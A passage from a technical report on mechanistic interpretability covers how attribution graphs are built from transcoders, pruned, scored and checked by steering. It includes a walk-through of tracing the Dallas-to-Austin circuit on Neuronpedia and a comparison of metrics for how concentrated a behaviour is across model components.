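With attention and normalisation frozen, the path from one feature's output to another feature's input is linear. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times the weight connecting them. For per-layer transcoders this is

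$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=W_{\text{dec},s}^{\top}\,J_{s\to t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ sums all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For a cross-layer transcoder, we sum this expression over all the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. One backward pass from $t$ gives all its incoming edges. Apart from constant terms, those edges sum to the input that $t$ receives before its threshold applies.

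The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens.

An invented example has three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the logit for "Austin". Dallas has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to Texas, so the edge between them is $2\times1.5=3$. If Texas has no other input, its activation is also 3. Texas has a weight of 2 to Austin, so that edge is $3\times2=6$. Dallas also has a weight of 1 directly to Austin, which gives an edge of $2\times1=2$. The logit therefore receives 6 from Texas and 2 directly from Dallas, for a total of 8.

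### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to find the nodes that matter most. A feature can matter through long chains as well as direct edges. To count both, we take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering its target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $S$ is the table of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

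$$B=S+S^2+S^3+\cdots=(I-S)^{-1}-I.$$

The term $S$ covers direct edges, $S^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. In the example, Texas supplies $6/8=0.75$ of Austin's input and Dallas supplies 0.25 directly. Dallas also supplies all of Texas's input, so its total influence is $0.25+0.75\times1=1$. Direct edges alone would make Dallas seem a third as important as Texas, even though all of Austin's input traces back to Dallas.

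Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that pushes against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

Pruning keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues chose both numbers by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but that can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then groups similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one graph, three features for different forms of the word "digital" became one supernode because it mattered only that the word starts with D.

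Some teams also limit the size of the graph before pruning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

### How complete a graph is

Two scores, completeness and replacement, measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. It defines replacement as the share of influence that follows complete paths from the prompt to the output through features alone.

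Suppose an error node supplies 1 of the 3 units entering Texas, and Dallas supplies the other 2. Assume also that Dallas gets all its input from the prompt. Dallas's total influence on Austin is then $0.25+0.75\times\tfrac23=0.75$, and the error node's is 0.25, so the replacement score is 0.75. To calculate completeness, we weight Dallas and Texas by their influence (0.75 each) and the logit by 1:

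$$\frac{0.75\times1+0.75\times\tfrac23+1\times1}{0.75+0.75+1}=0.90.$$

Completeness is higher because it gives Texas credit for the two-thirds of its input that the graph explains.

On one example prompt, a cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer graph had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Some of this gap may reflect path length, because longer paths have more places where an error node can enter. The scores can also change with the text. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both rose as conversations got longer, for reasons that are still unclear.

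A high score shows that features account for most of the graph, but the original model may still compute the answer differently. The scores also apply to the whole graph, not the simplified diagram that readers usually see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The omissions can be large. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that Marks and others actually interpreted in their earlier work on sparse autoencoders had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

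### Why a small graph may not mean a simple mechanism

The size of an attribution graph depends on the model, but also on several choices by the researchers. The pruning threshold is the easiest to see. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, at four thresholds:

| Node influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
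| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The model and the prompt were the same each time, but the largest graph had almost nine times as many nodes as the smallest.

Ameisen and colleagues also chose the transcoder's sparsity, aiming for active features in the low hundreds because that gave readable graphs. A larger $\lambda$ would have made the graphs smaller and moved more of the computation into error nodes.

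The total number of features can also change which nodes represent a word, because larger transcoders tend to split a general feature into narrower ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became less general as the transcoder grew.

The graph also depends on the target chosen. By default, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Users can instead trace the difference between two logits. If we trace "Austin" minus "Sacramento", for instance, features for naming a capital in general may drop out of the graph.

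A small graph can also be a sign of failure. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) hypothesizes that a sparse, fragmented graph may mean a computation has broken down. The transcoder can fail too. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

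Researchers comparing two behaviours by graph size should use the same transcoder and thresholds, choose similar prompts and targets, and report the completeness of both graphs. A large difference under those conditions could be evidence about the model.

### How many features belong to the model

Even with the same settings, some of a graph's nodes may come from the transcoder's training and not from the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 13 public transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared each feature's encoder and decoder with those of single neurons and called close matches "neuron features". These were a minority of features, but they were active so often that they accounted for about half or more of the activity in later layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of graph nodes for every transcoder but one.

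Features that don't match a neuron seem to depend much more on chance than those that do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. In one pair, where each transcoder had a million features, the two had only about 22,000 features in common, and nearly half of those matched neurons.

They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

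This fits the finding by Arora, Wu and colleagues that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of features. Transcoders can still be useful, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a feature that clearly responded to the phrase for 75.6% of them, while single neurons almost never did. They are unsure whether the model represents those phrases separately.

Some of the instability may also come from how researchers limit the number of active features. In tests of sparse autoencoders, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that an older design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately at a similar sparsity.

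### Graphs decided at the margin

The rule that chooses the active features can also make a graph's predictions wrong. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that link sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. These autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest positive feature scores and sets the rest to zero. The Pythia-70M autoencoders keep 16 of 32,768 features.

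Suppose $k=2$ and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. If ablating an earlier feature lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 3.0 to zero, and the third's rises from zero to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second activation falls by 0.2 and the third doesn't change. Li calls a feature's distance from the cutoff for selection its margin.

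Such switches were common. On five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, ablating a single feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the activations.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new score of every feature and then applies the TopK rule again. On the main Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. When Li ablated all 16 active features at once on that pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631.

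Better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the model's output. On a subject–verb agreement task, Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true one. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 obtained by predicting no change.

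The reason is that many of the switches from one feature to another have little effect on the model itself. At a switch, the autoencoder's description of the activations changes abruptly, but its reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of the jump. Li's test held the reconstruction error fixed, so nothing cancelled the jump.

The cutoff also makes graphs from different training runs look more different than they are. Li trained autoencoders from six random starts and rewrote the features of one as combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of a graph when Li kept all of the other autoencoder's features, but only 47% when Li kept just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. A feature's absence from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the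 feature may have fallen just below the cutoff.

These results may not apply equally to the transcoder graphs described above. When Li tested autoencoders that use ReLU, a rule that keeps every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Many transcoders that work with circuit-tracer, including those for Qwen-3 and Llama 3.2, use ReLU, so they probably have a much milder version of the problem. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, where an activation jumps when it crosses the threshold, but none of Li's autoencoders used that rule.

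### Checking a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test whether it also holds for the original model. They usually change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues tested the Dallas question on Gemma 2 2B. The graph had a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers multiplied these features by −4 and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, setting them to ten times their original strength. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). This is good evidence that the model first works out the state, although the changes to the features were far larger than anything in normal use.

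Ameisen and colleagues tested Haiku on the sum 36 + 59. The attribution graph had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right but the last digit was wrong, as expected from the graph. It was harder to explain why the answer was 98 in particular. The 8 would fit if the model had added 9 to itself, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

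When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in their case studies, the effects were typically the ones they expected, but these checks are easier to pass than they may seem. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and tried several ranges of layers, then used the range with the largest effect. Also, if a graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation behind the edge from A to B. Checking whether C and the output also change is a better test of the graph.

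Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The predicted effects matched the actual ones quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how their internal states changed. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Claims about short chains are therefore more trustworthy than claims about long ones, unless researchers have tested the long chain directly.

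### What the graph leaves out

A graph with frozen attention weights can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Query-key attribution is meant to fill this gap. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. Sometimes the missing step is the interesting one. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces "B" back to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

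Researchers hold attention fixed both when they build a graph and when they test it with interventions, so the graph can pass the usual checks and still leave out the main reason for the model's answer.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when it recognises a name. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Similarly, if a model complied with a harmful request because something had suppressed its refusal features, those features would be missing from the graph unless a researcher already knew to add them.

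## Tracing a circuit on Neuronpedia

Anyone with a web browser can build an attribution graph on Neuronpedia, a free, open-source website for studying the internals of language models. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. Its creator, Johnny Lin, leads it at the interpretability organisation Decode Research, with funding from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and others. The site added circuit tracing in 2025, after Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library.

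Neuronpedia lists about 40 models, but users can trace only some of them. Tracing needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model, and many of the listed models have only sparse autoencoders. The main options for tracing are Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and, since January 2026, the Gemma 3 models. Gemma 2 2B is the best model to start with, because most of the published examples use it and users can steer its features from within the graph.

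### What a feature page shows

Each feature has a page that shows texts that strongly activate it, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, how often it is active, and usually a short, automatically generated label. Users can also enter their own text to see where the feature activates.

A feature's example texts depend on the collection they come from. Neuronpedia's page on one Gemma 3 27B feature draws its examples from 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each, taken from two sets of chatbot conversations. If a feature responds to something that rarely comes up in such conversations, its examples may be misleading.

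A language model writes each feature's label, and *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) shows that the label can change with the information the model is given. The older method gave the model the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and the model described one layer 21 feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The newer method also lists the tokens the feature promotes, and the label became "cities". Another feature was labelled "citation numbers" under the older method. The newer method included the token that followed each example, which was always 8, and the label became "say 8". Lin warns that the newer method may be worse at spotting subtle patterns that run over longer texts.

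A label is therefore only a hypothesis. It summarises when a feature was active in a small sample, and nobody has tested whether the model uses the feature as the label suggests. A good labelling score doesn't show this either, because Thomas Heap and others found that features from an untrained model with random weights can score about as well as features from a trained one (cited in Birardi and Paulo, 2026, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*).

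### The Dallas prompt, step by step

**Entering the prompt.** On the circuit tracer page, the user clicks "New Graph", chooses Gemma 2 2B and types "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph explains whatever the model predicts, so it helps to check first that the prediction is right. The wording also affects the prediction. In two published runs, Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 30% on this wording and 44% on "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

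**Choosing the target.** The tracer starts from the likely next tokens, each of which is a node at the top of the graph. Clicking "Austin" shows what feeds into it. In the run by Hanna and colleagues, the next most likely tokens were "not", "the", "Texas" and "Fort", so some features in the graph may be there because of those tokens. The graph explains only the next token, so if the answer were "Saint Paul", it would explain only "Saint".

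**Setting the thresholds.** A low node threshold gives a tidy graph but can remove a feature that matters, so users should check whether their explanation still holds at a higher threshold. The saved links to two of Hanna and colleagues' public graphs use different thresholds, 0.6 for the Dallas prompt and 0.7 for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan. Any difference in the number of nodes on screen would therefore be partly due to the settings.

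In the graph, token positions run from left to right and layers from bottom to top. In the public Dallas graph, the six features labelled "Texas" are all above the word "Dallas", between layers 4 and 20. Four features for naming a capital city are above the last word, "is", between layers 7 and 21. One of them is the layer 21 feature that Lin's method labelled "cities". This suggests that the model recognises Texas at "Dallas", and attention then carries this information to "is", where the model uses it to pick a capital.

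One easy mistake is to assume that a feature is about the word at its position. The position shows where the feature is active, and attention has already mixed in information from earlier words. Another is to stop after finding the expected path, which may not be the only one. In a joint report by five research organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", but also has shortcuts straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

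**Pinning and grouping.** Clicking a node while holding Ctrl (Cmd on a Mac) pins it to a separate, smaller diagram. Holding G and clicking several pinned nodes merges them into a supernode, which the user can name. The public graph's annotators made five: "capital", "state", "Texas", "preposition followed by place name" and "capital cities / say a capital city".

This is the most subjective step, because the user decides which features to keep and which to treat as the same. Birardi and Paulo count 21 pinned features in the public diagram, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output runs entirely through the features in the diagram. The diagram is easy to understand, but it leaves out most of the computation that the full graph traces.

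**Steering.** The last step is to test the explanation by changing the activations of a node or supernode and running the model again. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, did this with two of the supernodes. Suppressing "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also add features that aren't in the graph, such as the California features in the test described earlier.

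Lin writes that this doesn't prove the explanation but is pretty strong evidence for it. That seems right, mainly because the model's wrong answers were the ones the explanation predicts. Without the "capital" step the model named the state, and without the "Texas" step it named another state's capital.

The evidence would be much weaker if "Austin" had merely disappeared. Birardi and Paulo compared groups of labelled features with random groups with the same number of features in the same layers. In three of their four sets of questions, the random groups suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. An experiment that steers a supernode therefore also needs a control that steers a random group of the same size.

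The strength of the steering also matters, because steering too weakly leaves the original answer in place and steering too strongly can make the text incoherent. Users should report every strength they tried.

### Comparing graphs from different prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call an attribution graph an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. There is evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this method, and instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table.

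To say anything about a behaviour in general, we therefore need several graphs, and we need to know that they are comparable. The following record is enough for most purposes:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Model, transcoder set, tool version and date | Different transcoders describe the same computation with different features |
| Exact prompt, number of tokens, target tokens and their probabilities | The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt |
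| Node and edge thresholds, and any cap on features | These can change the size of the graph severalfold |
| Number of nodes and edges after pruning | This is the size being compared |
| Share of influence from error nodes | A small graph may be small because the transcoder missed most of the computation |
| The same results for several paraphrases | They show how much the numbers vary when the question stays the same |
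| The same results for a matched control prompt | They show which nodes have nothing to do with the behaviour |

The share of influence from error nodes is 1 minus the replacement score. Pruning can make this share look too small if it simply deletes nodes. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this by adding each deleted feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Anyone reporting a score should also say whether it is for the whole graph or only for the pinned features.

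A good control for the Dallas prompt would be "The weather in the state containing Dallas is". It has the same number of words and still mentions Dallas and a state, but it doesn't ask for a capital. Features that appear in both graphs are probably not specific to naming capitals. If five paraphrases of one question gave graphs of between 40 and 90 nodes, a difference of 20 nodes between two questions would mean very little.

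Saving the graph file isn't enough to keep this record. Under the file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, the only required details about how a graph was made are its name, the model, the prompt and its tokens. The thresholds, other settings and tool version are optional, so two files marked "gemma-2-2b" may come from different transcoders. The website's software also changes. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a new engine that now runs all of the site's tracing and steering, so it is safest to make all the graphs for a comparison at about the same time.

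### Grouping features automatically

An experienced user needs about two hours to analyse one prompt by hand, according to an estimate that Birardi and Paulo cite from a video panel of researchers who work on attribution graphs. At that rate, comparing ten prompts with five paraphrases each would take about a hundred hours.

Probe prompting automates the grouping of features into supernodes. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes a handful of short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then measures every feature in the graph on these probes and uses fixed rules to assign each one a role. For example, a feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word, is classified as a detector for that word. Features with the same role and name become a supernode.

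The method names one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the probes, it peaks at "is", "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". On the Dallas prompt alone, it looks like a feature for the word "is", because it is active there.

On the Dallas graph, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Their completeness was 0.83 and their replacement score 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made diagram. The automatic groups contain over twenty times as many features, and including more features tends to raise both scores, so the higher scores don't show that the automatic groups are better.

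Birardi and Paulo's causal test is more informative. They suppressed the supernodes for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched to the second answer. Only the Dallas graph has human labels, so they first tried to make prompts about cities in the other 49 states produce "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups for Dallas and 38 with the human ones. It worked for none with random features and for at most 6 with the most influential features in the graph. The automatic groups seem to work about as well as the human ones here, although both tests used automatic groups for the other state.

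They then tried swaps between many pairs of answers in four sets of questions:

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

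The success rates are biased upward, because for every pair the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes and, where the default strength failed, searched for a better one. They did the same for the random groups, so the difference between the two columns is good evidence that the labels are meaningful. It is less clear whether the grouping, the transcoder or the graph caused the poor results on paintings.

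Analysing one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics chip, not counting the swaps. But Birardi and Paulo tested the method only on two-step factual questions in one small model, and they didn't check how sensitive the results are to the thresholds in their rules. The test also needs a clear alternative answer. Texas can be swapped for California, but there is no obvious equivalent for a behaviour such as refusal.

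### Beyond the standard website tracer

The circuit-tracer library uses the same method as the website but gives the user more control. For Gemma 2 2B, it runs on a free Google Colab machine, but for larger models Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB of graphics memory. Their package page lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma 3 27B. Version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the main index of Python software, comes from someone else's copy of the project, which is another reason to record the exact version.

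Library users can also steer a model while it writes a longer text. Gemma 2 2B normally continues the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish features at every step, it continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This suggests that separate features determine the topic and the language.

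Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the library now works with any model in the widely used Transformers format once the user writes a short mapping. The user still needs transcoders for that model, which take a lot of compute to train. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's set of transcoders for Gemma 3, comes in several widths. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that wider transcoders allow a richer analysis, but suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 if the analysis takes too much compute.

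Two additions from April 2026 go beyond ordinary transcoder graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds attention to the graph. The method works on Qwen3-1.7B and uses the Lorsa heads described earlier, which appear as triangles among the round transcoder nodes. Clicking a triangle shows which features at the two positions made the head attend from one to the other.

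This could explain why attention connects "Dallas" and "is", which is the largest gap in the Dallas example. The explanation would still depend on how well the Lorsa heads match the model's real attention, so it would need the same steering tests as any other graph.

The other addition is a viewer for the sparse Python model that Gao and colleagues released. It shows a neuron, the residual channels it reads from and writes to, and the other neurons that use those channels. Negative activations are also meaningful in this model. For example, one neuron is strongly positive at the keyword `for` and strongly negative at the function `sorted`, so its page shows examples of both.

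The viewer covers only the MLPs, so it can't show all of a circuit like the one for closing quotation marks, where an attention head does the last step. Lin and colleagues also warn that the work is not yet fully validated and advise caution before using it for research.

Outsiders can't use any of these tools to trace a closed frontier model. Tracing requires the model's weights, to read and change its activations, and transcoders trained on those activations. A developer that offers its model only through a chat window or an API provides neither. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers the method only for open-weights models. Neuronpedia has graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they are examples that Anthropic made and chose to publish. Visitors can explore those graphs but can't trace new prompts or paraphrases of the existing ones, so they can't check how typical the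 examples are.

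## Measuring how concentrated a behaviour is

The methods described so far produce either a circuit or a list of component scores. To claim that one behaviour is more localised than another, researchers have to reduce that result to a single number. They can do this in several ways, which can give opposite answers for the same model.

### Measures that use ablation

The most direct measure is circuit size at a fixed faithfulness. We rank the components by importance, write $C_k$ for the circuit made of the top $k$, choose a threshold $\tau$ such as 85%, and find

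$$k_\tau=\min\{k:F(C_k)\ge\tau\},$$

where $F$ is faithfulness as defined earlier. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how models trained on protein sequences detect repeats, uses this measure. The researchers tested circuits of 100, 200, 300 components and so on until one passed 85%, then narrowed down the size by binary search.

Binary search works only if faithfulness rises steadily with circuit size. Faithfulness can fall when the next component in the ranking works against the right answer, and it may then cross the threshold several times. The choice of threshold also matters, as the two-stage refusal circuit at the start of this report showed.

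CPR, a metric from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, avoids the need to choose a threshold. It is the area under the faithfulness curve across all circuit sizes. If the top 1% of components are enough for full faithfulness, the area is close to 1. If faithfulness grows in proportion to circuit size, the area is 0.5.

The benchmark's other measure, CMD, also penalises circuits that overshoot the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CMD for explaining everything a model does to produce a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is therefore the better of the two measures for most safety questions.

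Both measures give small circuits very little weight. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a circuit recognition score that corrects this:

$$\text{CRS}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\min\{1,F(C_{k_j})\}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights $w_j$ are the gaps between the tested sizes on a logarithmic scale, as in the compactness measure that came with MAttr.

The choice of summary metric can decide which circuits look better. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two rankings of components. The first gave fairly faithful circuits from the smallest sizes onwards. The second had no faithfulness until about 1% of the components were in the circuit, and then it overshot. The second ranking scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, but the first scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59). If "localised" means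 that a small set of components is enough, CRS comes closest of the three to measuring it. Its weakness is the cap at 1, which gives a circuit that doubles the model's preference the same score as one that matches it.

### Measures that use only the scores

A faithfulness curve takes a new round of ablation for every circuit size. Other measures need only the attribution scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$. One of them is the participation ratio,

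$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i|a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

which estimates how many components effectively contribute. If four components hold shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is $1/(0.49+0.01+0.01+0.01)\approx1.9$. For ten components with equal shares it is $1/(10\times0.01)=10$.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses the ratio to study how varied language models' answers are, traces it to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean. Because the ratio squares the scores, large ones dominate it. Suppose one component holds half of the attribution and a thousand others share the rest equally. The ratio is about 4, although half of the behaviour comes from the thousand smaller components. A similar measure that uses entropy gives about 63 for the same scores, because it is more sensitive to small scores.

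The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, ranges from 0 when all scores are equal to nearly 1 when one component holds everything:

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{|a|_{(k)}}{\sum_i|a_i|}\cdot\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}.$$

Here $|a|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met all of them.

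Finally, we can simply report the share held by the top $k$ components, which is the sum of the $k$ largest absolute scores divided by the sum of all of them. These invented cases show how the measures differ:

| Scores | Participation ratio | Gini | Share of the top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 70% |
| Ten equal scores | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| First case plus 96 components that score zero | 1.9 | 0.98 | 70% |
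| First case with every component split into two equal halves | 3.8 | 0.45 | 35% |

One of Hurley and Rickard's criteria is that adding zeros should make a distribution sparser, which makes sense if we want to know what share of the model takes part. The Gini coefficient meets this criterion, so it depends on how many idle components we count. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, most of which do little for any one task, so a Gini coefficient of 0.98 for neurons may be quite ordinary.

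The participation ratio doesn't change when we add idle components, but it depends on how finely we divide the active ones. We can't use either measure to fairly compare a circuit of heads with a circuit of neurons.

Researchers can also report how few units hold a given share of the total. *READ* (2026), which traces a video model's decisions to parts of the video, finds the smallest share of cells that holds half the attribution. This was 1.9–2.8% for the paper's own method and 6.6–8.6% for an older one. The paper also measures how often high-scoring cells are next to each other. On that measure, a control map that always highlights the centre of the picture gets a perfect score without using the model.

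Attribution scores can make a behaviour in a language model look more concentrated than it is. This may happen when a saturated gradient gives an important edge a score of zero. Attribution-based measures are useful for quick comparisons, but researchers still have to ablate the components to check the results.

### When effects cancel

Ablation can also mislead. Suppose four components add +3, +2, −4 and +1 to a logit difference, for a total of 2. A circuit containing only the +2 component also gives 2, so its faithfulness is 100%. It also passes the necessity test, because ablating that component leaves the other three, which sum to zero.

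The smallest faithful circuit for this behaviour contains only the +2 component. It omits the −4 component, which has the largest effect of the four. Removing the −4 component would raise the model's preference from 2 to 6. If fine-tuning weakened that component, the behaviour would get much stronger, but a monitor on the +2 component would show no change.

The participation ratio of these scores is $10^2/30\approx3.3$, which is closer to the truth. Circuit size also depends on how we build the circuit. If we add components in order of absolute score, starting with −4, faithfulness goes from −200% to −50%, then 50%, then 100%, so we need all four to pass an 85% threshold. If we start with the highest positive score, the +3 component alone gives 150% and passes. Two procedures that both return a single component can also choose different ones.

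This is one way that pruning can arrive at a misleadingly small circuit.

### When components back each other up

Suppose components A and B can each produce a behaviour alone. The model's preference is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Patching one component at a time therefore gives both a score of zero.

If a third component, C, adds 0.1 on its own, it has the only nonzero score, so the participation ratio is 1 and C holds 100% of the attribution. The behaviour then looks perfectly concentrated in C, even though A and B can each contribute ten times as much.

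A search for the smallest faithful circuit makes a different mistake. It returns a circuit containing only A or only B, with a faithfulness of $1/1.1\approx91\%$, even though disabling the behaviour would require ablating both.

Real models have backup components. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and other heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group by itself, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so patching wrongly ranked the backups above the name movers.

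The solution comes from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so simply comparing what happens with and without her throw suggests that her throw made no difference. It does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

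The method ablates one component while keeping some later ones at their original activations, so that those later ones can't compensate. Nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over many random choices. With this change, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Some heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit matter mainly in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports tests of all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from this circuit. One head in layer 10 scored −0.24 alone, but its contribution in pairs with other heads was +1.02. Two more scored close to zero alone (−0.05 and −0.02) and had pair contributions of 0.59 and 0.46. The ten heads came from an already known circuit, so the result doesn't show how common such heads are in the rest of the model.

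### Random and adversarial ablation

The cancellation example passed because we ablated the other three components all at once. A stricter test keeps the circuit and ablates different subsets of everything else. If the rest of the model is irrelevant, ablating any subset of it should leave the behaviour unchanged.

With the +2 component kept, there are eight ways to ablate the other three, and they give outputs of 2, 5, −2, 3, 1, 6, −1 and 2. Only two of these match the full model's output of 2, but the average of all eight is also exactly 2, so averaging the outputs would hide the errors. We therefore average the absolute errors, which gives 2, as large as the behaviour being measured.

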